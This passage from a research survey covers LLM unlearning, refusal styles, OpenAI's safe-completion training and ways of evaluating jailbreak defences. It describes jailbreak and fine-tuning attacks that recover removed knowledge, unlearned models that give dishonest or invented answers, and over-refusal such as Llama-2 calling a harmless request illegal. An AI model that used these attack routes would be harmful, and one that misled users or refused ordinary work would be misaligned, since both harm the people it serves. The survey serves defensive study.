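In the open-book test, the prompt contains the answer. Barez and colleagues warned that a model might also assemble an answer from harmless knowledge it kept. They distinguish knowledge, such as a specific fact, from a capability, which combines many pieces of knowledge, often from several fields. A developer can identify the documents that teach a fact, but will find it much harder to identify those that taught a model to solve problems, because that ability draws on language, logic and general science.

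A model that has unlearned how to exploit a software flaw might work out the method again from basic programming concepts. Programmers need those concepts, so the developer cannot add them to the forget set. Barez and colleagues therefore want evaluations to check whether a model can rebuild a lost capability, as well as whether it can repeat the deleted content. They also warn that removal can create blind spots. A model that no longer understands security flaws may fail to avoid them when it writes code.

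They support this with reasoning and earlier studies rather than an experiment of their own, so it is unclear how often models rebuild missing knowledge from what they still know. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* are some evidence against it, since they kept their general knowledge but could not work out most of the missing answers. However, many of those questions concern experimental findings that nobody could deduce from general principles, and models this small reason poorly. A better test would use problems that a capable person could solve from the permitted knowledge alone.

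By contrast, *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions* (2025) examined a model trained on all of TOFU, a collection of questions about invented authors, except the forget set. The model had not been trained on the answers to the forgotten questions, yet a considerable portion of its responses contained them. The paper suggests that the model inferred some answers from similar examples in the rest of the data. The effect could be smaller for real scientific knowledge, because invented biographies may follow patterns that make guessing easy. Still, a correct answer after unlearning does not prove that the method failed to remove something.

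### Multi-step questions and reasoning traces

Some questions require a forgotten fact without asking for it directly. A model might no longer say where a composer was born but still name the river that runs through the composer's home town. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) tests current unlearning methods on these multi-hop questions, which link several facts, and on attempts to recover forgotten knowledge. It finds that this knowledge can leak through other chains of reasoning and is often easy to recover, sometimes easier with multi-hop questions than with direct ones. The benchmark covers explicit facts and excludes harmful behaviour, and language models wrote and judged much of it.

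Reasoning models add another route. These models write out intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace, before they give a final answer. Once the model has written the trace, it becomes part of the text from which the model computes the answer. For a question $x$, a trace $r$ and an answer $y$,

$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x) = \sum_r \pi_\theta(r\mid x)\,\pi_\theta(y\mid x,r).$$

The first factor is the probability that the model writes a particular trace, and the second is the probability of the answer given that trace. Suppose a model answers a question correctly only 2% of the time after unlearning when it doesn't reason. With reasoning, it recalls or works out the missing fact in 40% of its traces and then answers correctly 90% of the time. If its other traces lead to the right answer 2% of the time, its overall accuracy is $0.4 \times 0.9 + 0.6 \times 0.02$, or about 37%. These invented figures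 illustrate how a test of direct answers could miss most of what a model can still do. A pasted document works similarly, except that the user, rather than the model, supplies the useful text.

For this reason, *REDaCT* (2026) defines successful unlearning in a reasoning model as removing the forget set's influence from both the traces and the final answers. *Auditing Reasoning-Trace Memorization Claims after Unlearning with Head-Conditioned Canaries* (2026) reviews several 2025 studies that found this necessary. One of them, R-TOFU, found that training a model to forget only the answers leaves significant remnants of the content in its reasoning. The same paper also warns that other factors can distort measurements of this leakage.

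In its main experiment, *ShadowBench* (2026) trained a model to forget Elon Musk. After one pass through the training data, the model's ROUGE score, which measures shared wording with a reference text, had collapsed, which suggested that the unlearning had worked. But the model still named him in its reasoning almost every time it solved a problem that depended on him. It did so less often only once training had begun to damage its general abilities.

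To check whether the name mattered, the researchers took 50 questions that the model Qwen3 had answered correctly by reasoning step by step, and told it not to mention the person's name in its reasoning. Accuracy fell from 100% to 63%, and they conclude that the name helps the model retrieve the facts. Some of the fall could be ordinary variation between attempts, because they had chosen only questions the model had already answered correctly. The instruction may also have distracted the model, which they could have tested by banning an unrelated word instead. The model still answered most of the questions correctly without mentioning the name.

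Two other studies score the traces themselves. *Reasoning Model Unlearning* (2025) has a language model sort traces on WMDP questions into four categories. Three of these count as failures, including the one for traces that introduce relevant facts or inferences. *CiPO* (2026) uses a scale from 0 to 1 to rate how far a trace retains, reconstructs or hints at the forgotten answer.

Both scoring methods count reconstruction as a failure, which makes sense for safety because a user can misuse a reconstructed answer as easily as a remembered one. But a model might score poorly even after unlearning had removed the original knowledge, since even a model that had never seen the forget set might reason its way to relevant facts. Scoring such a model the same way would show how much of the leakage better unlearning could prevent. The *Deep Ignorance* models could provide a rough baseline for biology,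 although they would first need training in step-by-step reasoning.

### What the user still has to supply

The main reply is that removal makes misuse harder, even if not impossible. A person who wants to restore missing knowledge through the prompt must find the right source, recognise that it is relevant and know what to ask about it. A novice may not know about a particular paper or technique that an unfiltered model could suggest but a filtered one might not. O'Brien and colleagues also point out that when a search tool can find the harmful information, a person could use the tool directly, so the model adds less.

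Fine-tuning has a similar cost. Li and colleagues spent more than $200,000 on the WMDP data and tests. O'Brien and colleagues take this as a sign that collecting good material for an attack could cost tens of thousands of dollars and require expert help. Computation is a much smaller obstacle, since each of their fine-tuning attacks took about 17 hours on two processors. Once someone compiles and shares a suitable dataset, later attackers avoid most of the expense.

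The filtered models improved when the researchers trained them on hazardous papers. Stephen Casper's statement in a University of Oxford news release (2025) that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts" therefore goes too far. EleutherAI describes the models as resistant to tampering rather than immune to it, and hopes that this will be enough against people who have little data.

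The open-book test doesn't measure how much harder misuse becomes when knowledge is removed from a model, because the researchers had already found the right abstract for every question. An AI system that can search the web might do some of this searching for the user. It could try a vague query, learn the technical terms from the results and search again. A filtered model may be worse at this because it doesn't know the terms at the start, but O'Brien and colleagues did not test this. A test could give the filtered and unfiltered models the same search tool and no documents. If the filtered model did much worse, filtering would still offer some protection even when the model can search.

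A model's ability to learn from documents could also be useful to a company that runs the model on its own servers. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the company could train one filtered model and connect it to a database of dual-use knowledge only when it serves a trusted user. A vetted biologist would get more complete answers without the company needing a second model, and other users would have no stored knowledge to extract with a jailbreak. Those users could still paste in documents from elsewhere, so the company would also need to filter prompts and responses.

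## Refusals that explain and partly help: safe-completion training

When a defence withholds an answer, the model still has to output something. The repeated fragments from Circuit Breaker and the stock apologies from Safe Unlearning described earlier come from responses to four sample requests that Zhang and colleagues print, each inside a hand-written jailbreak prompt. Both patterns appeared in three of the four samples, on Mistral-7B as well as Llama-3.1-8B, and none of those responses gives a reason for withholding the answer.

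Both defences did produce reasons for the fourth request, which was about tampering with a rental scooter. The Safe Unlearning refusal mentioned the law, the terms of service and the danger to other road users. Ordinary refusal training produced a brief reason in the first of the two responses that the jailbreak prompt asked for. The prompt may have helped, because it asked for that first response to be well behaved.

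The bare apologies are surprising, since GPT-4o was told to "clarify the reasons" when it wrote the training refusals. A likely explanation is that the apology is easier to learn, because most refusals open with much the same one while the reasons vary by request. The four examples were chosen rather than sampled at random, so they can't show how common bare apologies are.

### Why forgetting does not choose a replacement

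For any prompt $x$, the probabilities of all possible responses add up to 1:

$$\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x) = 1$$

Training that lowers the probability of one answer must raise the probability of others, and a forgetting loss has no term that controls which ones. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer a probability of 0.60, a paraphrase of it 0.30, a refusal 0.09 and nonsense 0.01. If training removes the harmful answer and the rest keep their proportions, the paraphrase rises to 0.75 and the refusal to only 0.225. If training also removes the paraphrase, the refusal rises to 0.90.

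Real training doesn't keep the probabilities of the other responses in proportion, because every response depends on the same weights. Changing those weights to suppress one text can make an unrelated string the most probable output. For example, when Zhang and colleagues trained a model without a refusal loss, it produced meaningless repetition such as "useruseruser".

Gu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearners Can Lie*, found a related pattern in models trained to unlearn hazardous biology with gradient ascent or NPO. For the first token of an answer, the models concentrated their scores on a few options, often rare or irrelevant ones. Such a model gives a meaningless output with high confidence, so a system that flags low confidence would miss the failure.

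The stock apologies suggest that even a model trained with a refusal loss such as Eraser's may learn only the most repetitive part of the refusals.

### The parts of a nuanced refusal

In a nuanced refusal, the model says what it is withholding, explains why and provides whatever help is safe. It also asks about the user's purpose if that is unclear and would change the response. A user who isn't told what is missing may mistake a partial answer for a complete one. The explanation helps a user with a legitimate need see whether the model misunderstood the request.

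Suppose someone asks what they can mix with potassium nitrate. They may be a gardener preparing plant food or someone who wants a mixture that burns. The table gives four invented responses.

| Kind of response | Example |
|---|---|
| Nonsense | "Nitrate TO mix nitrate TO mix TO" |
| Stock refusal | "I'm sorry, I can't assist with that." |
| False claim of ignorance | "I don't know what potassium nitrate is." |
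| Nuanced refusal | "I won't suggest mixtures that burn, because potassium nitrate feeds fires and people can get badly hurt. To feed plants, dissolve it in water at the rate on the label, and store it away from heat and fuel. What are you growing?" |

A gardener who gets nonsense will probably assume a fault and try again. One who gets the stock refusal won't learn from it that a question about tomatoes would have been fine. The claim of ignorance could be the most misleading, because the gardener may conclude that there is no known danger. That claim would be honest if the model really had lost the facts.

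Gu and colleagues count a response as dishonest if the model invents a substitute for forgotten knowledge, confidently reconstructs that knowledge, or admits ignorance but retracts the admission when the user asks again. They tested nine unlearning methods on Zephyr-7B and Llama-3-8B. One method, IDK+AP, trains the model to answer "I don't know" to questions from the forget set. The resulting model often gave that answer in conversation but still answered many multiple-choice questions on the same material correctly.

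Even when an unlearned model chooses "I don't know" from a list, the option's meaning may have little to do with the choice. Gu and colleagues added "I don't know" as a fifth option to multiple-choice questions, and models unlearned by gradient ascent or NPO chose it often. They chose the fifth option about as often when it read "I like the weather in California". When the researchers shuffled the options, the NPO model picked "I don't know" 19.2% of the time and the weather sentence 17.7% of the time, both close to the 20% expected from guessing. Before the shuffle, the model had been avoiding the first four positions regardless of what was in the fifth.

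### How safe-completion training works

OpenAI's safe-completion training leaves the knowledge in the model and trains it to write a response that is as useful as the safety policy allows. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues developed it because refusal training teaches a model to judge the request, which often doesn't reveal the user's purpose. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), they gave o3, a model trained to refuse, two versions of a technical question about igniting material used in fireworks. Both asked for the same information, but o3 answered the neutral version in full and refused the more suspicious one.

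GPT-5, which had safe-completion training, responded to the neutral version by withholding the technical figures and explaining that they could enable harm. It then referred the user to fire-safety standards and manufacturers' data, and offered to draft a checklist for suppliers. This response has every part of a nuanced refusal except the clarifying question.

The training has two stages. In the first, a model receives a prompt with the relevant safety policy, reasons about the policy and writes a response. Yuan and colleagues then remove the policy from the prompt and train the model to reproduce the reasoning and the response. The model learns to choose between a direct answer, a safe completion that stays general, and a refusal that gives a brief reason and suggests alternatives.

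The second stage uses reinforcement learning. For each response, one grader gives a safety score $S$ and another a helpfulness score $H$, both from 0 to 1. The reward is their product:

$$R = H \cdot S$$

$H$ can be high because the response does what the user asked, or because it helps indirectly through a well-reasoned refusal and useful alternatives. A serious breach of the policy sets $S$ to 0, so the reward is 0 no matter how helpful the response is. A minor breach only lowers $S$. The scores below are invented.

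| Response | $H$ | $S$ | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer with dangerous instructions | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Detailed answer with a minor breach | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.72 |
| General guidance and alternatives | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| Bare apology | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |

The reward favours general guidance over an apology, which is the purpose of the method. But the detailed answer with a minor breach scores higher than both. With these figures, the general guidance scores higher than the detailed answer only if the breach lowers $S$ below two thirds. Multiplying the scores therefore doesn't guarantee that the model will stay within the policy. That depends on how much the safety grader lowers $S$ for small breaches.

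OpenAI also had to rewrite its policy on illegal activity. The old policy required the model to refuse requests that looked like attempts to get instructions for wrongdoing. The new one prohibits responses that would make a harmful act materially easier, and allows general information that would not. If a user states a clear intention to cause harm, the model should decline politely, even when the information would otherwise be permitted.

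### Comparison with refusal training

Yuan and colleagues trained and compared two versions of a model similar to o4-mini that differed only in the type of safety training. They also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, but these models differ in many other ways, so that comparison is weaker evidence about the method.

The test used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, with four responses to each. A reasoning model sorted the prompts into benign, dual-use and malicious, and labelled each response safe or unsafe. It rated only the safe responses for helpfulness, from 1 to 4.

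In the controlled comparison, safe-completion training made responses to dual-use prompts safer and slightly more helpful. Safety on benign and malicious prompts stayed about the same, apart from a small decline on malicious prompts about illegal activity. GPT-5 Thinking was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones.

In the controlled comparison, helpfulness rose most on malicious prompts, by more than one point. Part of this gain comes from the scoring scale, which gives a hard refusal the lowest score and a response with safety advice at least a 2. The gain shows that the model learned to write fuller refusals, but it doesn't show that anyone found them useful.

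Human ratings address this better. Reviewers compared pairs of responses to 2,000 prompts about illegal activity. They didn't know which model had written each response, and they judged safety for themselves instead of applying OpenAI's policy.

| Comparison | Rated safe, refusal training (%) | Rated safe, safe completion (%) | More helpful, refusal training (%) | More helpful, safe completion (%) |
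|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled pair | 87 | 90 | 30 | 53 |
| o3 and GPT-5 Thinking | 85 | 90 | 32 | 56 |

The remaining helpfulness comparisons were ties. The controlled pair differed only in safety training, so its result is good evidence that people find these responses more helpful and no less safe.

Yuan and colleagues also looked at 620 prompts related to biological risk. In the controlled pair, safety was the same and helpfulness rose by about half a point. Of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe responses, 14.7% carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. These percentages don't measure how often either model gave an unsafe response. The controlled result suggests that safe-completion training made biology responses more useful, but other differences between o3 and GPT-5 may explain some of GPT-5's advantage in safety.

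### Dependence on the model's judgement

A safe-completion model retains the knowledge it withholds, so every response depends on its judgement of how much detail is safe. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026) tested this judgement with sets of prompts that present the same task with different apparent intents. Some models gave abstract but still unsafe answers, and some changed their behaviour after a minor paraphrase. Others failed to recognise that a prompt called for restraint, or recognised it but did not show restraint. Average scores hid many of these inconsistencies.

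The earlier calculation assumed that a partial answer kept 70% of the benefit and only 10% of the harm. A safe-completion model has to estimate those shares implicitly. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker can start with a general question and push the model toward specifics. Their main test drew on prompts from ChatGPT users, so it provides little evidence of how well the training resists automated attacks such as GCG or PAIR.

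Unlearning would have an advantage here if it really removed the dangerous details, because a misjudged response could not reveal them. Developers could also combine the two methods, using unlearning for a few especially dangerous details and safe completion for the rest of the topic. Yuan and colleagues did not test this combination.

### What users think of refusals

A 2024 study by Wester and colleagues, cited in the refusal taxonomy *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), found that users often considered brief refusals more frustrating, less useful and less appropriate than informative ones.

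Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, ran a larger experiment with 480 people, who rated eight responses each. Participants read a neutral request along with a benign or malicious motive that they were to imagine having. One request was for classic jokes, either for a light-hearted book or to rework into something offensive. GPT-4o had written five kinds of response in advance:

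- a direct refusal, with no reason
- a refusal with an explanation
- a redirection to a safer topic
- partial compliance, which gives general information without actionable detail
- full compliance

Participants preferred full compliance, whatever their motive. Among the refusals, they liked partial compliance best. Compared with full compliance, it lowered positive ratings such as satisfaction and helpfulness by less than half as much as direct refusal did. Explanations and redirections rated between partial compliance and direct refusal, and explanations rated slightly higher than redirections, particularly on transparency.

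This supports giving partial help, but Zheng and colleagues defined partial compliance as a deliberately vague or incomplete response without any explicit refusal, which is different from a nuanced refusal. They describe its effect as an illusion of compliance. Some participants may have liked it because they didn't notice that anything was missing. The experiment did not include a response that gave the same information and admitted what it left out. Such a response might score lower, but it would be more honest, and a gardener could act on the knowledge that the advice was incomplete.

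The participants were all in the United States, saw only single exchanges and had to imagine their motives. The requests were also mild. People who need urgent advice about a medicine may react to vagueness differently from people who want jokes.

Training doesn't necessarily produce a refusal style that users like. Zheng and colleagues found that nine language models used partial compliance less than other kinds of refusal. Six models of the kind developers use to score responses in training often ranked it lowest. OpenAI's reward for safe completions, by contrast, explicitly gives credit for indirect help.

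The frequency of refusals may matter as much as their style. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) suggests that people may see an occasional refusal as caution but repeated refusals as incompetence, and notes that researchers have seldom studied this. An unlearned model could be especially prone to this problem, because someone who works in a field the model has unlearned would repeatedly get refusals or poor answers.

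### Explaining a forgotten danger

A model has to know that a danger exists to explain it, but it often doesn't need to know how to cause it. For example, a model can explain its refusal to describe a mixture that burns by saying that potassium nitrate makes fires burn more intensely, without giving a recipe. Eraser's low over-refusal rate on questions about hazards suggests that this general knowledge can survive unlearning, although the test did not check whether the explanations were correct.

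Sometimes unlearning removes knowledge of the hazard itself. Gu and colleagues give the example of Vioxx, a painkiller that left the market because of severe heart risks. A model invented a description of the drug after unlearning with RMU and produced repeated symbols after unlearning with NPO. Gu and colleagues call it essential to unlearn such knowledge, but a patient who finds an old packet of Vioxx needs to know about this risk. The invented description is worse for that patient than the symbols, because the symbols at least look like a failure.

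Partial help requires more knowledge than a refusal does. To advise a gardener on storing potassium nitrate, a model has to know that it must be kept away from fuel. If unlearning has removed that fact, the model can still refuse to discuss mixtures, but its storage advice may be dangerous. A model also needs some knowledge of a procedure to decide which parts are harmless to describe. Removing the details makes the model less likely to reveal them, but more likely to misjudge which parts are harmless.

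If developers train such a model to give reasons anyway, the reasons will probably be general or false. A general reason, such as "This could be harmful", applies to almost any refused request and doesn't help anyone correct a misunderstanding. A false reason could frighten the gardener into throwing away useful fertiliser, or hide the real risk. Users can't easily tell which reasons the model has invented.

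### Unlearned models trained to give reasons

Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable LLM Unlearning Through Reasoning*, trained unlearned models to explain their refusals. For each item $x$ in the forget set, a DeepSeek reasoning model wrote a reasoning trace $r$ and a refusal $y_s$ with a constructive alternative. Their method, targeted reasoning unlearning (TRU), minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{TRU}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi_\theta(r\mid x) + \log \pi_\theta(y_s\mid x,r)\big] + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}}$$

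The first part trains the model to reason about whether the question falls within the forbidden subject and then to refuse. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}}$ combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on a retain set, and $\alpha$ sets its weight.

A DeepSeek model also scored the results from 0 to 10. The table shows the scores for Zephyr-7B. The first three score columns are for questions about hazardous biology, and the last three are for ordinary MMLU questions.

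| Training | Relevance | Rejection | Helpfulness | Readability | Specificity | Logic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.86 | 0.04 | 0.19 | 5.53 | 3.45 | 3.64 |
| NPO | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.71 | 0.88 | 0.69 |
| RMU | 2.89 | 2.89 | 0.01 | 7.15 | 6.42 | 5.86 |
| TRU | 6.72 | 6.56 | 7.75 | 7.13 | 2.56 | 2.88 |

TRU produced much better refusals than the other methods. Average quality on ordinary questions hardly changed, from 4.21 to 4.19, but only because higher readability made up for answers that were less specific and less logical. RMU scored higher on ordinary questions than the original model. Forgetting biology can't easily explain that improvement, which is a reason to treat the scores with some caution. DeepSeek may also have favoured refusals in the style of its own training examples.

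None of the scores measures whether a reason is true. When Liao and colleagues removed the reasoning traces and kept the refusals, the average score on hazardous questions rose from 7.01 to 8.99, but the score on ordinary questions fell from 4.19 to 2.87 because the model had begun to refuse too much. The traces seem to help a model decide which questions to refuse, but a refusal can score highly without them.

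The method also conflicts with complete forgetting. Liao and colleagues write that the traces contain knowledge the model should lose, because the model uses it to recognise related questions. A trace could name a general hazard without revealing how to cause it, but a detailed one might teach part of what the forgetting loss tries to remove. For the final refusals, they told DeepSeek to avoid any content mentioned in the question. This lowers the risk of a leak but makes it hard to tell the user specifically what the model is withholding.

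Gu and colleagues aimed for a simpler kind of honesty, in which the model admits that it can't answer and keeps to this when asked again. Their method, ReVa, changes the target in RMU's loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ReVa}} = \mathbb{E}_{x_f}\lVert h_\theta(x_f) - c\,v\rVert^2$$

ReVa replaces RMU's random direction with $v$, a direction computed from 20 prompts that the RMU model had refused. On questions about hazardous biology, RMU alone refused or expressed uncertainty 1.4% of the time. Adding ordinary training on "I don't know" raised this to 63.4%, but the model kept to its refusal in both rounds on only 26.2% of the questions. With ReVa, the model refused or expressed uncertainty on 60.9% of the questions and kept to its refusal in both rounds on 45.4%. When ReVa was applied to a model unlearned with another method, BLUR, the corresponding rates were 64.3% and 63.0%.

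Consistently admitting ignorance is better than inventing an answer, but it doesn't explain why the model can't answer. It is also doubtful that the model can identify what unlearning removed. The RMU model with ReVa chose "I don't know" on only 7.2% of the multiple-choice questions, slightly less often than with RMU alone. ReVa may simply have taught it to recognise the subject and refuse open-ended questions about it.

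*ALTSTEER* (2026) proposes steering a model's internal state toward explanations and safe alternatives as it writes a refusal, without changing the decision to refuse. A similar method might improve the stock apologies of an unlearned model, but it could not supply facts the model no longer has about a hazard.

### Reasons to keep a refusal short

Explaining a refusal can reveal something useful to an attacker. If a model explains that it left out a temperature because the process fails without the right one, it confirms that the temperature matters. Shumailov and colleagues raised a similar concern about refusals that show which ideas are worth pursuing. A reason such as "this could injure people" avoids the problem because it names the harm but not the mechanism.

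Long explanations can also sound like lectures to people who have done nothing wrong. Llama-2, for example, described a question about buying a can of coke as a request for something illegal, so its mistaken explanation also accused the user of wrongdoing. Someone with a legitimate need may prefer a short apology to a paragraph on ethics. Omitting the explanation also prevents an unlearned model from inventing a reason for its refusal.

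These arguments for a bare refusal are strongest when the user clearly intends harm, since a clarifying question would then serve no purpose. They are weaker for dual-use requests, where a bare refusal may mostly harm legitimate users. Two sentences are often enough to say what the model is withholding and what it can offer instead.

A brief refusal can harm a user who is in danger. *Reasoned Safety Alignment* (2025) treats self-harm as a case where an outright refusal may make things worse, and trains the model to respond with support. Its training data included only 524 such examples, 357 of them adversarial prompts, but the paper reports that a small number of careful examples was enough for the model to learn the pattern.

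## Measuring these limits

How often an attack appears to succeed depends heavily on the rule that defines success. To evaluate CKU, Shi and colleagues used one of the simplest rules, a search for refusal phrases.

### Refusal keywords

Keyword rules remain common because they need little compute. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) labels about 215,000 responses. Its main rule searches each one for 30 phrases and always gives the same result. The paper acknowledges that a response can contain such a phrase and still comply, and that an unusually worded refusal may contain none. It also reports labels from a language model, to check that its conclusions don't depend on the rule.

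Some lists of refusal phrases include ones that also appear in ordinary answers. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Dual-constrained Erasure for Robust LLM Safety Alignment*, propose an unlearning method meant to stop a model from merely hiding knowledge. Their 24 refusal keywords include "However", "It's important to" and "illegal", and their refusal rate is the percentage of responses that contain at least one keyword. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) uses a list of 18 phrases, including "Sorry" and "As an", and counts any response that contains none of them as a successful jailbreak.

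The table applies both lists to invented replies about potassium nitrate.

| Reply | Li, Li and colleagues | *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness* |
|---|---|---|
| "I'm sorry, I can't assist with that." | Refusal | Refusal |
| "I won't suggest mixtures that burn, because people can get hurt. To feed plants, dissolve it in water." | Refusal | Successful attack |
| "Potassium nitrate feeds tomatoes well. However, measure it carefully." | Refusal | Successful attack |
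| "As an ingredient of fertiliser, it supplies nitrogen and potassium." | No refusal | Refusal |
| "I don't know what potassium nitrate is." | No refusal | Successful attack |
| "Nitrate TO mix nitrate TO mix TO" | No refusal | Successful attack |

Under both lists, the stock apology counts as a refusal. The nuanced refusal counts as one only under the longer list, and under the shorter list it counts as a successful attack. But under the longer list, a complete answer to a harmful request would also count as a refusal if it contained the word "However".

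Nonsense counts against a defence under both lists, so a method that outputs gibberish could get a higher attack success rate than one that gives harmful advice with a warning.

Li, Li and colleagues used keywords to measure refusals and had a language model rate the harmfulness of each response from 1 to 5. The two measures often diverge. On Qwen2.5-3B, gradient ascent had a refusal rate of 79.6% and an average harm score of 2.18, while Erasure of Language Memory, another unlearning method, had 81.1% and 1.41. Among the paper's main results with refusal rates between 78% and 82%, harm scores ranged from 1.41 to 2.40.

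The harm score is also biased against partial help. A response that declines or changes the subject gets a 1, the best score. A response that offers a warning or general information gets a 2, even though the instructions describe it as free of objectionable content. If a model replaced 30% of its refusals with safe general advice, its average score would rise by 0.3. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, CKU and the new method differ by only 0.04. Lu and colleagues avoided this problem in the Eraser tests by counting both scores as safe, but their measure then gave no credit for the advice.

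### Graders that read the whole response

A language model can judge what a response contains, but its accuracy depends on how researchers frame the question. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, compared six automated graders with human labels on two sets of responses. Five of the graders used the same language model, so differences among them came mainly from their procedures.

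JADES was the most accurate grader. It splits a harmful request into weighted sub-questions and scores the response on each. Its verdicts matched people's on 92.3% of one set and 95.2% of the other. StrongReject came next, with 89.5% and 93.0%. It checks for a refusal first, then rates how specific and convincing any other response is. A grader from JailbreakBench, which asks for a single overall verdict, did worse. One of the two sets came from the developers of JADES, which may have favoured it, but JADES led on both.

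A grader's rate of agreement with people can be misleading on its own. In one set of 330 responses, none of them refusals, people considered only 73 of the attacks successful, so a grader that labelled every attack a failure would have agreed with them 77.9% of the time. The JailbreakBench grader agreed with them 85.5% of the time, but more than a third of the attacks it labelled successful had failed.

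False positives matter most when a defence works well. Let $p$ be the true share of harmful responses, $s$ the share of these that the grader detects, and $f$ the share of harmless responses that it wrongly labels harmful. The measured rate is then

$$\hat p = s\,p + f\,(1-p).$$

JADES had the lowest false positive rate on the larger set, 5.8%. With that false positive rate, if $s$ is 90% and only 2% of responses are harmful, the measured rate would be about 7.5%, and most of the apparent successes would be grading errors. Researchers who know $s$ and $f$ can correct for this with $p = (\hat p - f)/(s-f)$. However, they need to estimate both on responses from the model they are testing, because a grader may almost never mislabel a plain apology but often mislabel a partial answer.

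Even an accurate harm grader leaves out much of what the earlier sections discussed. StrongReject gives every refusal a score of zero, whether or not it includes an explanation. The explanation and any safe help need separate scores.

### Written answers and multiple-choice answers

*LLM Unlearning Under the Microscope* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 unlearning methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using the biology questions from WMDP. Such tests usually take whichever of the letters A to D has the highest probability as the model's answer, so the model doesn't have to write anything.

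On one question, a model unlearned with NPO and another unlearned with RMU both switched from the correct letter to the same wrong one, so a multiple-choice test would score them as identical successes. When the researchers asked for a written answer, the NPO model repeated a meaningless fragment and the RMU model produced an unrelated phrase, neither of which resembles the output of a model that lacks the relevant knowledge.

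NPO and RMU also changed the letter probabilities in different ways. NPO reduced the scores of all four letters to nearly the same low value and gave nonsense tokens the highest scores. RMU kept the letters among the plausible outputs but changed their ranking.

Fan and colleagues scored written answers with a separate model trained to judge whether one statement follows from another. Their entailment score is the percentage of responses from which the correct answer follows. NPO and RMU could have the same multiple-choice accuracy but quite different entailment scores. A low score is still ambiguous, because gibberish also scores low.

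Tasks with written answers also revealed damage to other abilities. Fan and colleagues used IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. NPO did much worse than RMU on these, although the paper describes the two methods' averages on general multiple-choice tests as similar. Some of the damage did show up on one of the multiple-choice tests, MMLU, where NPO scored 46% and RMU scored 60%.

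Methods that train a model to refuse did better when questions called for written answers, because a multiple-choice test that compares only four letters gives the model no way to refuse. For example, direct preference optimisation, with refusals as the preferred answers, looked weak on multiple-choice questions but better on written ones. Its IFEval and GSM8K scores stayed close to the original model's.

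Despite its name, the study's written test, Open-QA, lists the four options in the prompt and includes two worked examples that show the model how to answer with one of them. Users don't normally supply the correct answer among a set of choices when they ask a question. Fan and colleagues also relied on automatic scores, and they acknowledge that human evaluation might reveal things those scores miss.

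Low accuracy can also reflect general damage when researchers compress a model by storing its weights with less precision. Fan and colleagues compressed models that had unlearned passages from books. With the unlearning method RMU, the score for knowledge of the forgotten text fell from 24.4 to 8.2, but the score for text the model should have kept also fell, from 59.6 to 25.8. With NPO, the same compression raised the score for forgotten text from 2.1 to 30.3.

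### Tests that can teach the model

Knowledge that a model appears to have forgotten can remain in its weights, so *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) argues that behaviour alone may not establish that unlearning has succeeded. Researchers therefore try to recover the knowledge, often by briefly fine-tuning the model and testing it again. In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) show that such a test may itself introduce the knowledge into the model.

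Feng and colleagues wrote 2,000 multiple-choice questions about TOFU's 200 invented authors and used them on Phi-1.5, which was released before TOFU existed and so could not have known anything about these people. After fine-tuning on 100, 200 or 500 of the questions, the model did significantly better on the remaining ones. Feng and colleagues attribute the improvement to patterns that the questions share. The set includes ten questions about each author, so this explanation requires that no author appear in both groups. If it is right, an unlearned model could improve in the same way without having kept any of the forgotten facts.

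A prompt can add information too. Feng and colleagues examined Enhanced GCG, an automated attack that produces a single 100-token string to use with every question. Drawn from a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the string can hold about $100 \times \log_2 32{,}000 \approx 1{,}500$ bits. They estimate that answers to 55% of some 1,300 four-option questions require about $1{,}300 \times 2 \times 0.55 = 1{,}430$ bits. The string is therefore long enough, in principle, to contain the answers that the attack seems to recover.

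This comparison shows only that the string has enough room to hold the answers. In the study that Feng and colleagues analyse, the attack used fewer than ten questions to produce the string, so there was little opportunity to encode the answers to the rest. Feng and colleagues give better evidence in a further experiment. They trained a copy of Llama-3.2-1B on the WMDP biology test until it had memorised much of it, then used seven questions to produce a string from that copy. The string raised the original model's accuracy from 39.9% to 53.8%. It may have conveyed knowledge or helped the model exploit clues in the answer options. In either case, a higher score after the attack does not prove that the model already knew the answers.

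The answer format had an even larger effect. Under Enhanced GCG, accuracy on the WMDP biology questions was 53.9% when the researchers compared the probabilities of the four answer letters, but 26.3% when they checked the answers the model wrote. After fine-tuning attacks, accuracy returned to about its original level when measured by letter probabilities, but not when the researchers compared the probabilities of the full answer texts, particularly for NPO.

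The answer format can reverse a conclusion about an unlearning method. Feng and colleagues searched for the shortest prompt that would make Zephyr-7B produce a correct answer, before and after unlearning. When the model had to choose among four letters, RMU and NPO both made correct answers slightly harder to elicit. When it had to write the answer, RMU again made correct answers harder to elicit, but searches succeeded more often after NPO than on the original model.

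They recommend that researchers limit and report how much information a test adds, and show results for several answer formats. They also suggest testing whether a very short prompt can make the model reproduce a long text it was supposed to forget. Success would be strong evidence that the text is still in the model, but failure would prove little. Their experiments show that these errors occur, but cover too few unlearning methods to show how often.

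### How many questions a test needs

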